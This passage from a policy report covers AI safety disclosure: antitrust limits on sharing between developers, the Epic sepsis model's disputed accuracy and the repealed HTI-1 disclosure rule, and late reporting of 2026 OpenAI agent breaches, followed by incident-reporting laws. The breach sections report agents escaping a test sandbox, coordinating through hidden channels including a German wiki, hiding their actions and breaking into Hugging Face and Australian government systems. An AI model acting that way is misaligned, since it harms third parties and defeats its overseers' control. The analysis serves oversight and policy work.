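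AI developers also lack the shared liability that gives nuclear operators a reason to police each other. If one company's model causes a disaster, its competitors may suffer from the public reaction and from stricter laws, but they do not have to help pay for the damage and might even gain that company's customers.

### Competition law

Competition law makes companies cautious about exchanging information with rivals, because firms that discuss their plans can also agree to raise prices or hold back products. The Forum says its legal arrangements are designed to comply with it. In 2014 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break competition law. Information about jailbreaks and attack methods is fairly similar. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* considers the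 2014 statement a useful model for sharing information about threats and vulnerabilities, but warns that it may not cover coordination on the pace of development or the timing of releases.

Agreements on pace carry more legal risk because a court could treat them as a deal between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* finds that existing statutes only partly protect cooperation between firms. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to coordinate on slowing down. Within days, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), alleging that the companies had unlawfully agreed to do so. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs based their complaint on the companies' own public statements.

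Anthropic proposed a limited waiver for coordination on safety, while OpenAI's Chris Lehane said the companies could work together without one, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports that by October AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that regulation combined with an exemption sounded like "moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leading companies from new competitors.

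Officials have been more relaxed about cooperation on safety itself. Stanley Woodward, the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law could allow it and offered to meet any developer with a concern. The department can also review a proposed arrangement and say whether it intends to challenge it. A developer could use this process to settle what it may tell its rivals about a near miss, but it would need to do so before the near miss occurs.

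## A sepsis warning model that hospitals could not check

The Frontier Model Forum's members share safety information with each other, but hospitals that buy AI systems are not part of that exchange and depend largely on what the developer tells them. From 2018, hundreds of American hospitals adopted a model from Epic Systems meant to warn of sepsis. In 2021 researchers at one hospital system found that the model had missed two-thirds of the cases there.

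Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the patient's organs. It accounts for nearly a million US hospital stays a year, and 12.5–15% of these patients die in hospital, according to *The Epic Sepsis Model Falls Short* (Habib, Lin and Grant, 2021). Early treatment with fluids and antibiotics makes survival more likely, but doctors often cannot tell whether a patient has sepsis until it is well advanced.

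By 2021, 56% of US hospitals and health systems were using Epic's electronic health record software. Epic's sepsis model ran inside that software and scored each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Each hospital chose a threshold, and a score at or above it set off an alert. The model was proprietary, and hospitals received the scores and an information sheet with Epic's own accuracy figures. Nobody had independently validated the model before the 2021 study, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021).

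### What the Michigan researchers found

Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than one without it. Random scoring would give an AUC of 0.5, and a model that always scored the patient with sepsis higher would have an AUC of 1.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) checked the model against the records of 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019 and found an AUC of 0.63. The following counts are from their results at an alert threshold of 6, which was within Epic's suggested range, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

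| Hospital stays | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model flagged 843 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis, or 33%. Only 12% of the 6,971 stays with an alert involved sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight patients to find one case. The alerts were only a little better than choosing patients at random, which would have found sepsis in 6.6% of them.

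Many of the correct alerts would also have added little, because doctors were already treating the patient. An alert could have helped most when a patient with sepsis had not received antibiotics in time. The model flagged 183 such patients, one for every 38 alerts.

### How both accuracy figures could be right

Most of the disagreement came from how each side defined sepsis and dated its onset. Epic had identified cases from hospital billing codes, which vary between hospitals and departments. It had dated onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The Michigan team used a clinical definition closer to that of the federal health agencies, and excluded scores that came after a clinician had acted.

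Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at noon and orders antibiotics, and the model's score jumps at 12:15 because it uses antibiotic orders as data. A test that counts this as a correct prediction makes the model look accurate, although the alert gives the doctor no new information. Researchers later suggested that the first model may have performed poorly outside Epic partly because it used antibiotics as a predictor.

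Epic disputed the study, Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that Epic was not wrong in its analysis, but that its definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients or hospitals. He also thought Epic's models deserved more scrutiny because the company controls the platform that other developers' models have to run on.

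A study of one hospital system may not be representative, and results elsewhere varied widely. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments and found a median warning time of zero minutes, so at least half of the warnings gave staff no head start. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside studies in which the first model's AUC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. Some hospitals could therefore achieve the performance Epic reported, but a hospital could not know whether it was one of them without running its own test.

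### Why hospitals could not set their own safeguards well

A hospital can limit the harm from an imperfect warning model by moving the alert threshold, assigning staff to respond to alerts, and telling doctors how far to trust the score. How best to do each of these depends on the model's error rates among the hospital's own patients.

The developer's AUC would have led a hospital to expect the model to catch far more sepsis cases for the same number of false alarms. If the scores of patients with and without sepsis follow bell curves of equal width, then at the false alarm rate seen in Michigan (17% of stays without sepsis), a model with an AUC of 0.76 would catch roughly 52% of cases and one with an AUC of 0.83 roughly 65%. Under the same assumption, a model with an AUC of 0.63 would catch roughly 31%, close to the 33% the researchers found. A hospital that accepted the threshold because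 it expected to catch more than half of all cases would have caught about a third.

Lowering the threshold would catch more cases, but staff would have to respond to more alerts. Even the threshold of 6 would have flagged about 22 patients a day in Michigan, of whom fewer than three had sepsis. If each assessment took 15 minutes, nurses would spend five and a half hours a day on them. A manager who did not know the false alarm rate could not plan for this work, and nurses who find no sepsis seven times out of eight may start to dismiss the alerts.

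The absence of an alert was potentially more dangerous. Sepsis occurred in 5.4% of stays without an alert, compared with 6.6% of all stays, so a doctor reassured by the lack of an alert would have been relying on a very small reduction in risk. Human review, which hospitals often treat as the safeguard against a model's mistakes, cannot catch the cases a model misses if reviewers see only the patients it flags.

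### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022 that used a different statistical method and let each hospital adjust the model using its own past records. Epic's internal tests at three sites gave AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86. The outside researchers who later evaluated the model cite a February 2025 Microsoft Teams meeting with two Epic employees as their source for these figures.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 patient visits and stays at four US health systems, all of which had adjusted the model to local data. To compare the systems, the study set each one's threshold at the score that would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

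| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Georgia) | MetroHealth (Ohio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Share of patients with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

The second version outperformed the first at all four systems, where the first version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. It also gave useful warning in the cases it caught, with the typical alert coming 1.4 to 7.1 hours, depending on the system, before clinicians showed signs of having recognised sepsis.

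However, one hospital system still could not rely on another's settings. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, perhaps far fewer. A high AUC did not guarantee reliable alerts either. MetroHealth had the best AUC, but a smaller share of its alerts were correct than in Oregon, because fewer of its patients had sepsis. Among 1,000 patients at MetroHealth, about 18 would have sepsis, and the model would catch 11 of them and raise about 39 false alarms. Among 1,000 patients in Oregon, it would catch 38 of 64 cases and raise about 112 false alarms.

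The last row of the table is a reason for caution about all the other figures. Epic advised against using scores from a patient's first hour if there was no blood count yet, because these scores varied too much. The study followed this advice, so its accuracy figures leave out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up almost a third of sepsis cases in Michigan.

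Measured accuracy also depends on whether researchers count patients or individual scores. A long stay can produce hundreds of scores. Counting by patient usually means checking whether any score before the onset of sepsis was high enough to trigger an alert, which gives the model many chances to be right. Counting by score means checking whether sepsis followed each score within a set time. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation* found that the model's second version had an AUC of 0.86 when counting by patient and 0.62 when counting by score, with about 24 false alerts for every true one. A developer could truthfully advertise the 0.86, even though the 0.62 better reflects the experience of a nurse who responds to every alert.

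Wong, Currey and colleagues advise hospitals to test the model on their own patients before relying on it. Some of the information a hospital needs does not exist until the model runs there, so Epic is not withholding it. Epic can still disclose how it defined sepsis, which patients it excluded and how it counted, so that a hospital can design a sensible test.

### The federal list of facts

In December 2023 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) finalised a rule, HTI-1, that required developers to give users this kind of information. The rule applied to health record software certified by the department's Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC). This let the government reach most of the market, because more than 96% of hospitals used certified software (HHS, 2023) and hospitals need it to take part in a Medicare programme that affects their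 payments.

The rule covered predictive models that developers supplied as part of certified software. Mondaq's *ONC Final Rule on Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* gives sepsis prediction as an example. From 1 January 2025, developers had to disclose 31 "source attributes" describing how they had built, validated and maintained each model. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) calls this the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified health records.

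The list included who developed and funded the model, its intended and out-of-scope uses, and the data used to train and test it. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) notes that the software had to display a plain-language description or link to one. Developers also had to keep the information up to date and summarise how they managed the model's risks, according to Ropes & Gray's *HHS ONC Finalizes Rule with New Requirements for Use of AI* (2023). The European Union similarly requires developers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that build on them.

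California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, compared the disclosures to a nutrition label (California Attorney General, 2026). Like a label, they could help only buyers who read them, and the developer still supplied the contents. But a standard list would have made it harder for a developer to report an AUC without explaining how it had tested the model.

### Why the government withdrew the list

On 29 December 2025, less than a year after the requirement took effect, HHS proposed to abolish it in a rule called HTI-5. The proposal would have removed 34 of the 60 criteria for certified software and revised seven more. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* states that one revision would "fully remove" the requirements for AI "model cards", its name for the disclosures. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* reports that the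 government cited a lack of demonstrated clinical benefit and the White House's policy of deregulating AI.

ONC received more than 6,400 comments on the whole proposal. The American Hospital Association, whose members were among those the disclosures were meant to help, supported removing duplicate criteria but asked ONC to keep this one, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. Bonta called it "one of the most significant guardrails currently in place on a federal level" (HealthLeaders).

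The final rule, published on 28 October 2026, removed 14 criteria instead of the proposed 34. ONC kept the criteria on privacy and security, which the hospital association had also defended, but abolished the source attributes and the risk management duties, effective 28 December 2026.

ONC's main evidence was developers' reports that most clinical users did not engage with the information, according to The National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*. This is plausible, since a nurse responding to an alert has little time to read about training data. It is also a failing by the rule's own standard, because HHS had wanted to give clinical users a consistent baseline of information. But the reports came from companies that bore the cost of the disclosures, and they covered only some of the possible readers. If a hospital committee reads a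 model's description before choosing a threshold, every patient there may benefit, even if no nurse reads it.

Separate evidence gives some reason to doubt that information alone changes what hospitals do. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version of Epic's model, while 95 had adopted the second. Some may have found that the old version worked for their patients, or may have been waiting to switch. But Wong, Currey and colleagues also say that health systems commonly adopt such tools without testing them locally. A hospital that doesn't test a model may not read its documentation closely either.

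ONC also argued that features already common in health software would remain available without a certification rule. That seems reasonable for a feature such as a family history form, because customers can see whether the software has it and complain if it disappears. It is less convincing for information about test results and excluded patients, because a customer may not know that anything is missing.

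Hospitals and clinicians objected that the change would leave them to vet AI models themselves, according to The Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026). HHS estimates that the whole rule will save more than $1.5 billion in regulatory costs, but it assumes that developers will invest the savings in new technology rather than lower their prices. ONC has said it may return to AI oversight in its next rule, HTI-6, which it could propose before the end of 2026. It is unclear whether that would include any new disclosure duty.

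In the meantime, hospitals can ask for the same facts in their contracts. The Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) advises them to review those agreements. A large university hospital can probably insist on disclosure, and has researchers who can test a model if the developer refuses. A small rural hospital has less bargaining power with a company as large as Epic, and may have no staff who could repeat the Michigan study.

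## OpenAI's agents in 2026 and the people who were told late

In 2026 several organisations learned that OpenAI's AI agents had got into their computers. Agents are models that carry out tasks by browsing the web and running programs, and OpenAI was using these internally for training and tests. Hospitals that bought Epic's sepsis model knew they were using it, but these organisations had never bought the agents and did not know at first that they were there. To warn them, OpenAI would have to examine its records of what the agents did and share what it found.

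### The Hugging Face breach in July

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents taking a test of their hacking ability left the closed environment meant to contain them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and described it as the work of an autonomous AI agent, according to the security firm Clearwater (2026). It announced the breach on 16 July. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that the agents were probably its own, and said so publicly that week. For at least four days, Hugging Face knew about the attack, while OpenAI had the agents' records but apparently did not realise that it was involved.

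METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published an investigation on 26 August. It found that about 1,200 agents that should have been working in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The attack seemed to be aimed mainly at finding out how the test was scored, rather than at stealing the answers. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia*, citing METR and another research group, Redwood Research, reports that the agents also tried to hide what they had done. Hugging Face could not have established most of this from its own systems, but METR could because OpenAI had agreed to give it access.

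OpenAI's announcement also led its competitor Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests. OpenAI began a similar review of its past training and tests, and in August it found that an agent had broken into an Australian government website.

### From the Medicare portal to the prime minister's office

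OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicines. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency. It then broke into Services Australia's statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and accessed some non-public statistics and the names of internal files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

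In November the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages after a senator asked for them. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used them to reconstruct who knew what. The dates below are in Australian eastern time.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | – |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
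| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox for tip-offs from the public | 29 |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Staff find the email in a daily check | 1 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm that the portal has a security weakness | 4 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute have learned of the breach | 4 |

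The whole sequence took 92 days. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts 84 days between the breach and the email, one more than the table, because it was still 18 June in the United States when the agent got in.

OpenAI was responsible for the first 83 days. For 54 days it had the records but had not noticed what they showed, so a law requiring it to report what it knew would have made no difference in that time. For the next 29 days OpenAI knew while Services Australia did not. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company told the government it had spent this time "validating and investigating the facts".

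Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in early September. Marles later said Altman had not mentioned the breach, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). It is unclear whether Altman knew about it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts, as KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports.

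The government was mostly responsible for the last nine days of the delay. Staff checked the inbox once a day, and it attracted hoaxes, so an email about a rogue AI agent may not have looked especially urgent or even real. OpenAI offered a briefing in its email, but Services Australia did not contact the company for details until 22 September, 12 days later. OpenAI was also partly to blame, because it could have written to the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber security agency, as it did in a later case.

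### What the delay prevented

Services Australia could not repair the weakness until it knew about it. The agency was working on repairs by 14 September, four days after the email arrived. If OpenAI had written on 12 August and the agency had responded at the same speed, the work would have started by about 16 August.

Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said attackers now exploit a newly detected weakness within about 10 hours on average, compared with about two and a half years before AI, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. OpenAI spent 29 days checking, about 70 times as long as those 10 hours. There is no sign that anyone else found this particular weakness, but Services Australia had no reason to look for other intruders until it knew one had got in.

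The late warning also kept the agency from taking precautions. Cybernews' *OpenAI agent hacks another Australian government system* reports that the agent retrieved login credentials, whereas OpenAI said in its email that it had found no evidence of this. If the agency had been warned in August, it could have changed its passwords without waiting to find out whether credentials had been retrieved.

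Other agencies needed the warning too. OpenAI's agents had also accessed websites belonging to the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the Victorian health department and the New South Wales crime statistics bureau. Marles called these contacts "entirely normal", but Cybernews cites a later ABC report that hundreds of agents had spent almost a week trying different ways to get at the Institute's data. An early warning would have let all three agencies check their records, and let others with public data portals test those portals for similar weaknesses.

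Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the breach minor and the portal's contents non-sensitive. But the 92-day delay did not depend on what the agent had found, and could have been just as long after a more serious theft. Kwon agreed that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not sent its email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

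### Faster notice in New South Wales

OpenAI told the authorities about another breach much sooner. On Tuesday 29 September it learned that an agent had obtained non-public fire statistics from the New South Wales parks service. It spent 48 hours reviewing what had happened and notified officials on 1 October.

Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI now monitored its models in real time during training, with an alarm that went off if they misused the internet. KBC reports that this was how OpenAI had been able to alert New South Wales within 48 hours. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the dates, because OpenAI and the state government both placed the access in June, and an alarm installed after June could not have caught it at the time. OpenAI also told ABC News that it had found the access during its wider review of past activity.

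The 48 hours therefore run from the discovery. Even if the access took place on the last day of June, OpenAI took 91 days to notice it, compared with 54 days in the Medicare case. OpenAI had cut the time it took to tell people what it knew from 29 days to two, but the New South Wales case doesn't show that it had become quicker at discovering breaches. Live monitoring may well help it discover new ones sooner.

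By early October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of security incidents involving its agents and was reviewing tests back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). There are probably more old incidents to find. OpenAI had also been slow to disclose at least one other case, in which its agents used a German wiki as a message board. The company kept quiet about this for weeks, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*.

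### When the law requires a report

OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to the Australian parliament that they could choose whether to notify anyone of such breaches, Reuters reports. The United States has no general duty to disclose dangerous AI behaviour either, according to CNA. California, New York and the European Union have narrower rules, and Australia plans to introduce its own.

| | Who must report | What they must report | To whom | Deadline |
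|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, since January 2026 | Frontier developers | "Critical safety incidents", most of which involve death, injury or a catastrophe | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
| New York, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Incidents defined much as in California | A new state office for AI | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
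| EU | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | "Serious incidents", such as deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure or serious damage to property | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets limits of 2 to 15 days |
| Australia, proposed | "Frontier AI" companies, not yet defined | Not yet defined | The Australian government | "Rapidly", with no number of days yet |

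California officials said that the Hugging Face breach did not meet the state's reporting threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara. This is understandable given the law's wording. When a developer loses control of a model or someone steals its weights, the law requires a report only if a person dies or is injured as a result. It also requires a report of harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. No one has reported a death, injury or harm of this kind from the Hugging Face breach.

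The remaining category, which requires no injury, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Agents that hide what they have done come closer to this description. But the law excludes tests designed to bring out such deception, and the developer is the first to judge whether the risk has risen. If it decides that the risk has not, the state may never hear of the incident.

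OpenAI did notify the EU about the Hugging Face breach. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the breach was reportable under European law but that future incidents may not be. Under the text of the Act, an incident could escape the reporting requirement in at least two ways. The Act's definition of a serious incident depends on harm that has already occurred, so an agent that enters a system and does little damage may fall outside it. The Act also regulates models that a company has placed on the European market, so it is less certain to apply to a model used only inside the company. The voluntary code, which OpenAI has signed, is more specific and gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

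If these rules had covered the Medicare breach, OpenAI would have had to report it by 15 August under New York's deadline, 17 August under the European code's five-day limit and 27 August under California's. The earliest deadline was 26 days before the email. But the reports would have gone to New York, EU or Californian officials, who would then have had to warn the Australian government. A duty to tell victims directly would have helped Services Australia more than a shorter deadline for telling a foreign regulator.

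All three deadlines also start when the developer learns of the incident, so none would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI noticed the breach. A developer doesn't have to report what is in its agents' records if it never examines them. This is a version of the incentive Dye identified, in which a firm may benefit from staying ignorant.

Regulators might also learn about incidents from US securities filings. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, CNA reports. A 2026 study in the journal *Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence* found disclosures in US securities filings for only 7 of 307 AI incidents, or about 2%. Companies did not necessarily break the law in the other 300 cases. An incident can harm people without mattering much to a large company's investors, and developers whose shares are not publicly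 traded, such as OpenAI at the time of these breaches, do not have the same duty. Still, the figure suggests that regulators would learn little about AI incidents from company filings.

### Australia's response

The Australian government ordered a rapid review of the Medicare breach and accepted all 18 of its recommendations on 10 November. These included considering a requirement to report, by a deadline, misaligned behaviour (actions by an AI system that its users did not intend) and cyber incidents caused by agents. Such a requirement would be broader than California's rule because it would not depend on injury or catastrophe.

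On the same day, the government announced that it would create a regulator with the power to impose "significant penalties". Frontier AI companies would have to maintain security controls, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation and notify the government of incidents. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the announcement did not define how "rapidly" companies must report or what counts as an incident. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027.

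The review also recommended considering changes to the criminal law, and officials will examine a possible offence of failing to prevent serious misconduct by an AI model. OpenAI is unlikely to face consequences for the June breach. The Australian Federal Police told parliament they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

OpenAI and Anthropic both told the inquiry they would welcome mandatory reporting. Kwon said it would set "clear expectations", since OpenAI had been inventing its own standard for voluntary notices. A common rule would also bind OpenAI's competitors.

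### Early notice or verified notice

OpenAI had some reason to check its findings before it notified anyone. It was searching the records of billions of agent runs, and some apparent break-ins would have turned out to be harmless. If it had sent repeated false warnings to more than 100 organisations, they might have started ignoring its emails, much as nurses may come to dismiss a sepsis alert that is usually wrong.

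But Services Australia was better placed to check this finding because it had the server. Its staff confirmed the weakness four days after reading the email, with a weekend in between, while OpenAI had spent 29 days on its own checks. When the victim can test a claim faster than the developer can, a developer that waits to be certain before telling the victim mostly adds delay.

An early warning can make sense even when the chance of a real breach is quite low. Suppose a false alarm costs an agency $20,000 in staff time, and leaving a real weakness open for another month causes expected damage of $500,000. Early notice is worthwhile if the breach has more than about a 4% chance of being real. The threshold would be higher for a very minor weakness, but OpenAI's staff were surely more than 4% confident once they had recorded the Medicare breach.

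Kwon now agrees that it is better to inform people "even with partial information". A company can send a short first notice that states what it has not yet established, then correct it later. The European code already works this way, with an initial report that the company later updates.

Unlike a private warning, a public report of a weakness could help attackers if it appears before the owner has repaired it. On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour, with six examples that did not appear to include the Medicare breach. Tom's Hardware reports that the framework puts cases affecting a third party on a "Slow Track", which would explain the omission. It makes sense to tell the public later, but that is no reason to delay a private warning to the organisation that has to make the repair. Government staff in Canberra worried that OpenAI would announce the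 breach before they were ready, according to the documents released in November.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI, a research organisation, observes that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, AI companies and their victims, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting laws. Its policy brief recommends that governments:

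- extend mandatory reporting to near misses
- cover incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use
- require independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses
- require more reliable ways to tell whose agent was responsible
- specify which records developers must keep
- try out safe harbours for candid, early reports
- make developers plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and spread the lessons across the industry

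The second recommendation would close the most obvious gap, since the agents in both the Medicare and the Hugging Face breaches were in training or testing. Near misses are harder to define. The agent's failed attempt to get data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, shortly before the Medicare breach, was arguably a near miss. A written report would probably have arrived too late to prevent the breach, but an alarm inside OpenAI might have stopped the agent in time.

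There could also be many near misses. If a company carries out two billion agent runs, and one in a million includes an attempt to get past a block, it would have 2,000 attempts to report. NASA's analysts handle far more aviation reports than that, but a regulator with fewer staff could ask for a prompt report whenever an agent gets into someone else's system, even if it does no damage. For attempts that the company's own controls blocked, it could ask for periodic totals. Officials could then see whether such attempts were becoming more common without having to review each one.

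The case for keeping records is stronger. OpenAI found the June breaches months later only because it still had the data. It is searching about 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, according to Information Age. At a typical cloud storage price of two cents per gigabyte a month, storing that much data for a month would cost about $1 million, roughly the cost of two days of searching. Cost is therefore a weak reason not to keep records of training and tests for a year or so. Privacy is a stronger concern for records that include customers' conversations, which may need to be deleted sooner or have stricter access controls.

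An independent investigator would also need records most. GovAI says that the voluntary investigations of the Hugging Face breach produced concrete lessons, but that their limited scope left important questions unanswered. A legal duty to investigate would stop developers from choosing what investigators examine, but governments would have to find people who understand the systems and do not depend on AI companies for their income. The duty would also need a threshold for which cases to investigate, because investigating each of the 100 or so cases OpenAI has given notice of would take more experts than any government is likely to have.

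Reduced penalties involve the hardest trade-off. Suppose a company faces a $10 million fine for a breach and thinks there is a 5% chance that anyone will discover it. Staying silent costs the company $500,000 on average. If the regulator halves the fine for companies that report, reporting costs $5 million, so a company that cares only about money still says nothing. The regulator would have to cut the fine by more than 95% to make reporting cheaper, which would remove most of the incentive to prevent breaches. It could instead keep the 50% reduction and fine companies more than $100 million for breaches they conceal.

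Australia may protect the information in a report instead of reducing the fine. A parliamentary committee recommended expanding "limited use protections", which restrict how the government can use information as evidence against the company that volunteered it. The rapid review recommended exploring a similar measure. Aviation's safe harbour offers comparable protection for deliberate breaches. But a breach involving AI agents would be harder to prove without the company's report, because nearly all the evidence may be in the company's own records. If the regulator cannot use the report and has no other evidence, the protection amounts to immunity. It is also unclear how a protection for voluntary disclosures would apply once reporting becomes compulsory, although it could still cover near misses and details beyond the legal minimum.

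Better records and more reliable ways to trace agents would make these protections easier to design. If they raised the chance of discovery in the example from 5% to 60%, staying silent would cost the company $6 million on average, and halving the fine would be enough to make it report.

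## California's frontier AI law and what it lets the state see

OpenAI chose when to tell the Australian government about the Medicare breach, and developers have likewise decided most of what outsiders know about AI models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and replaced some of that discretion with legal duties. Developers must now report some incidents and describe their tests, safeguards and internal use of models.

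### What developers publish by choice

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to assess the risks of their models and to be open about how they did it. The promise was voluntary, and disclosure since then has been uneven.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academic researchers compile, scores developers on 100 questions about what they make public, such as where they got their training data and how much computing power they used. The average score in the 2025 edition was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Some of the drop may be due to new questions and the addition of new companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek. The index measures openness, not safety, so a company can earn points for publishing a bad result.

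In a narrower count, the research firm SemiAnalysis looked for safety test results for 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The Indian Express reports that SemiAnalysis found results for a specific, named model in 31 cases (3.6%), and that the results were available by launch in only nine. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American companies, so the count does not establish that Chinese developers disclose less. Leading US companies have published safety reports for some major models, but a count that included every minor American release since 2021 might also produce a low percentage.

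The Chinese companies may have run tests and kept the results private. As in Dye's model, outsiders cannot distinguish a company that found a problem from one that never tested for one.

### "Trust but verify"

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier, broader bill, SB 1047, in September 2024 and asked a group of academics how California should govern frontier AI. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), recommended an approach it called "trust but verify". Under this approach, the state relies on developers' expertise because they know the most about their models, but it requires them to disclose their practices and supports independent ways of checking them. Bommasani and colleagues named whistleblower protection and third-party evaluation among the main tools.

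SB 53 follows the first half of this advice more closely than the second. The law applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to its text in AGORA's archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Most duties fall only on "large" frontier developers, whose annual revenue, including affiliates' revenue, exceeds $500 million.

| Duty under SB 53 | Missing knowledge it reaches | Who can check the answer |
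|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Safeguards, as the company plans them | Anyone can read the plan, but only insiders can see whether the company follows it |
| Publish a model report with each release | Which released models exist; summaries of test results | Outsiders can test the released model, but cannot see the company's full results |
| Send the state summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use | Test results and, indirectly, which internal systems exist | The Office of Emergency Services receives the summary without the underlying data |
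| Report critical safety incidents | What has gone wrong | The state can ask questions once it knows of the incident |
| Allow risk staff to report dangers without retaliation | Potentially all four kinds | The Attorney General can investigate |

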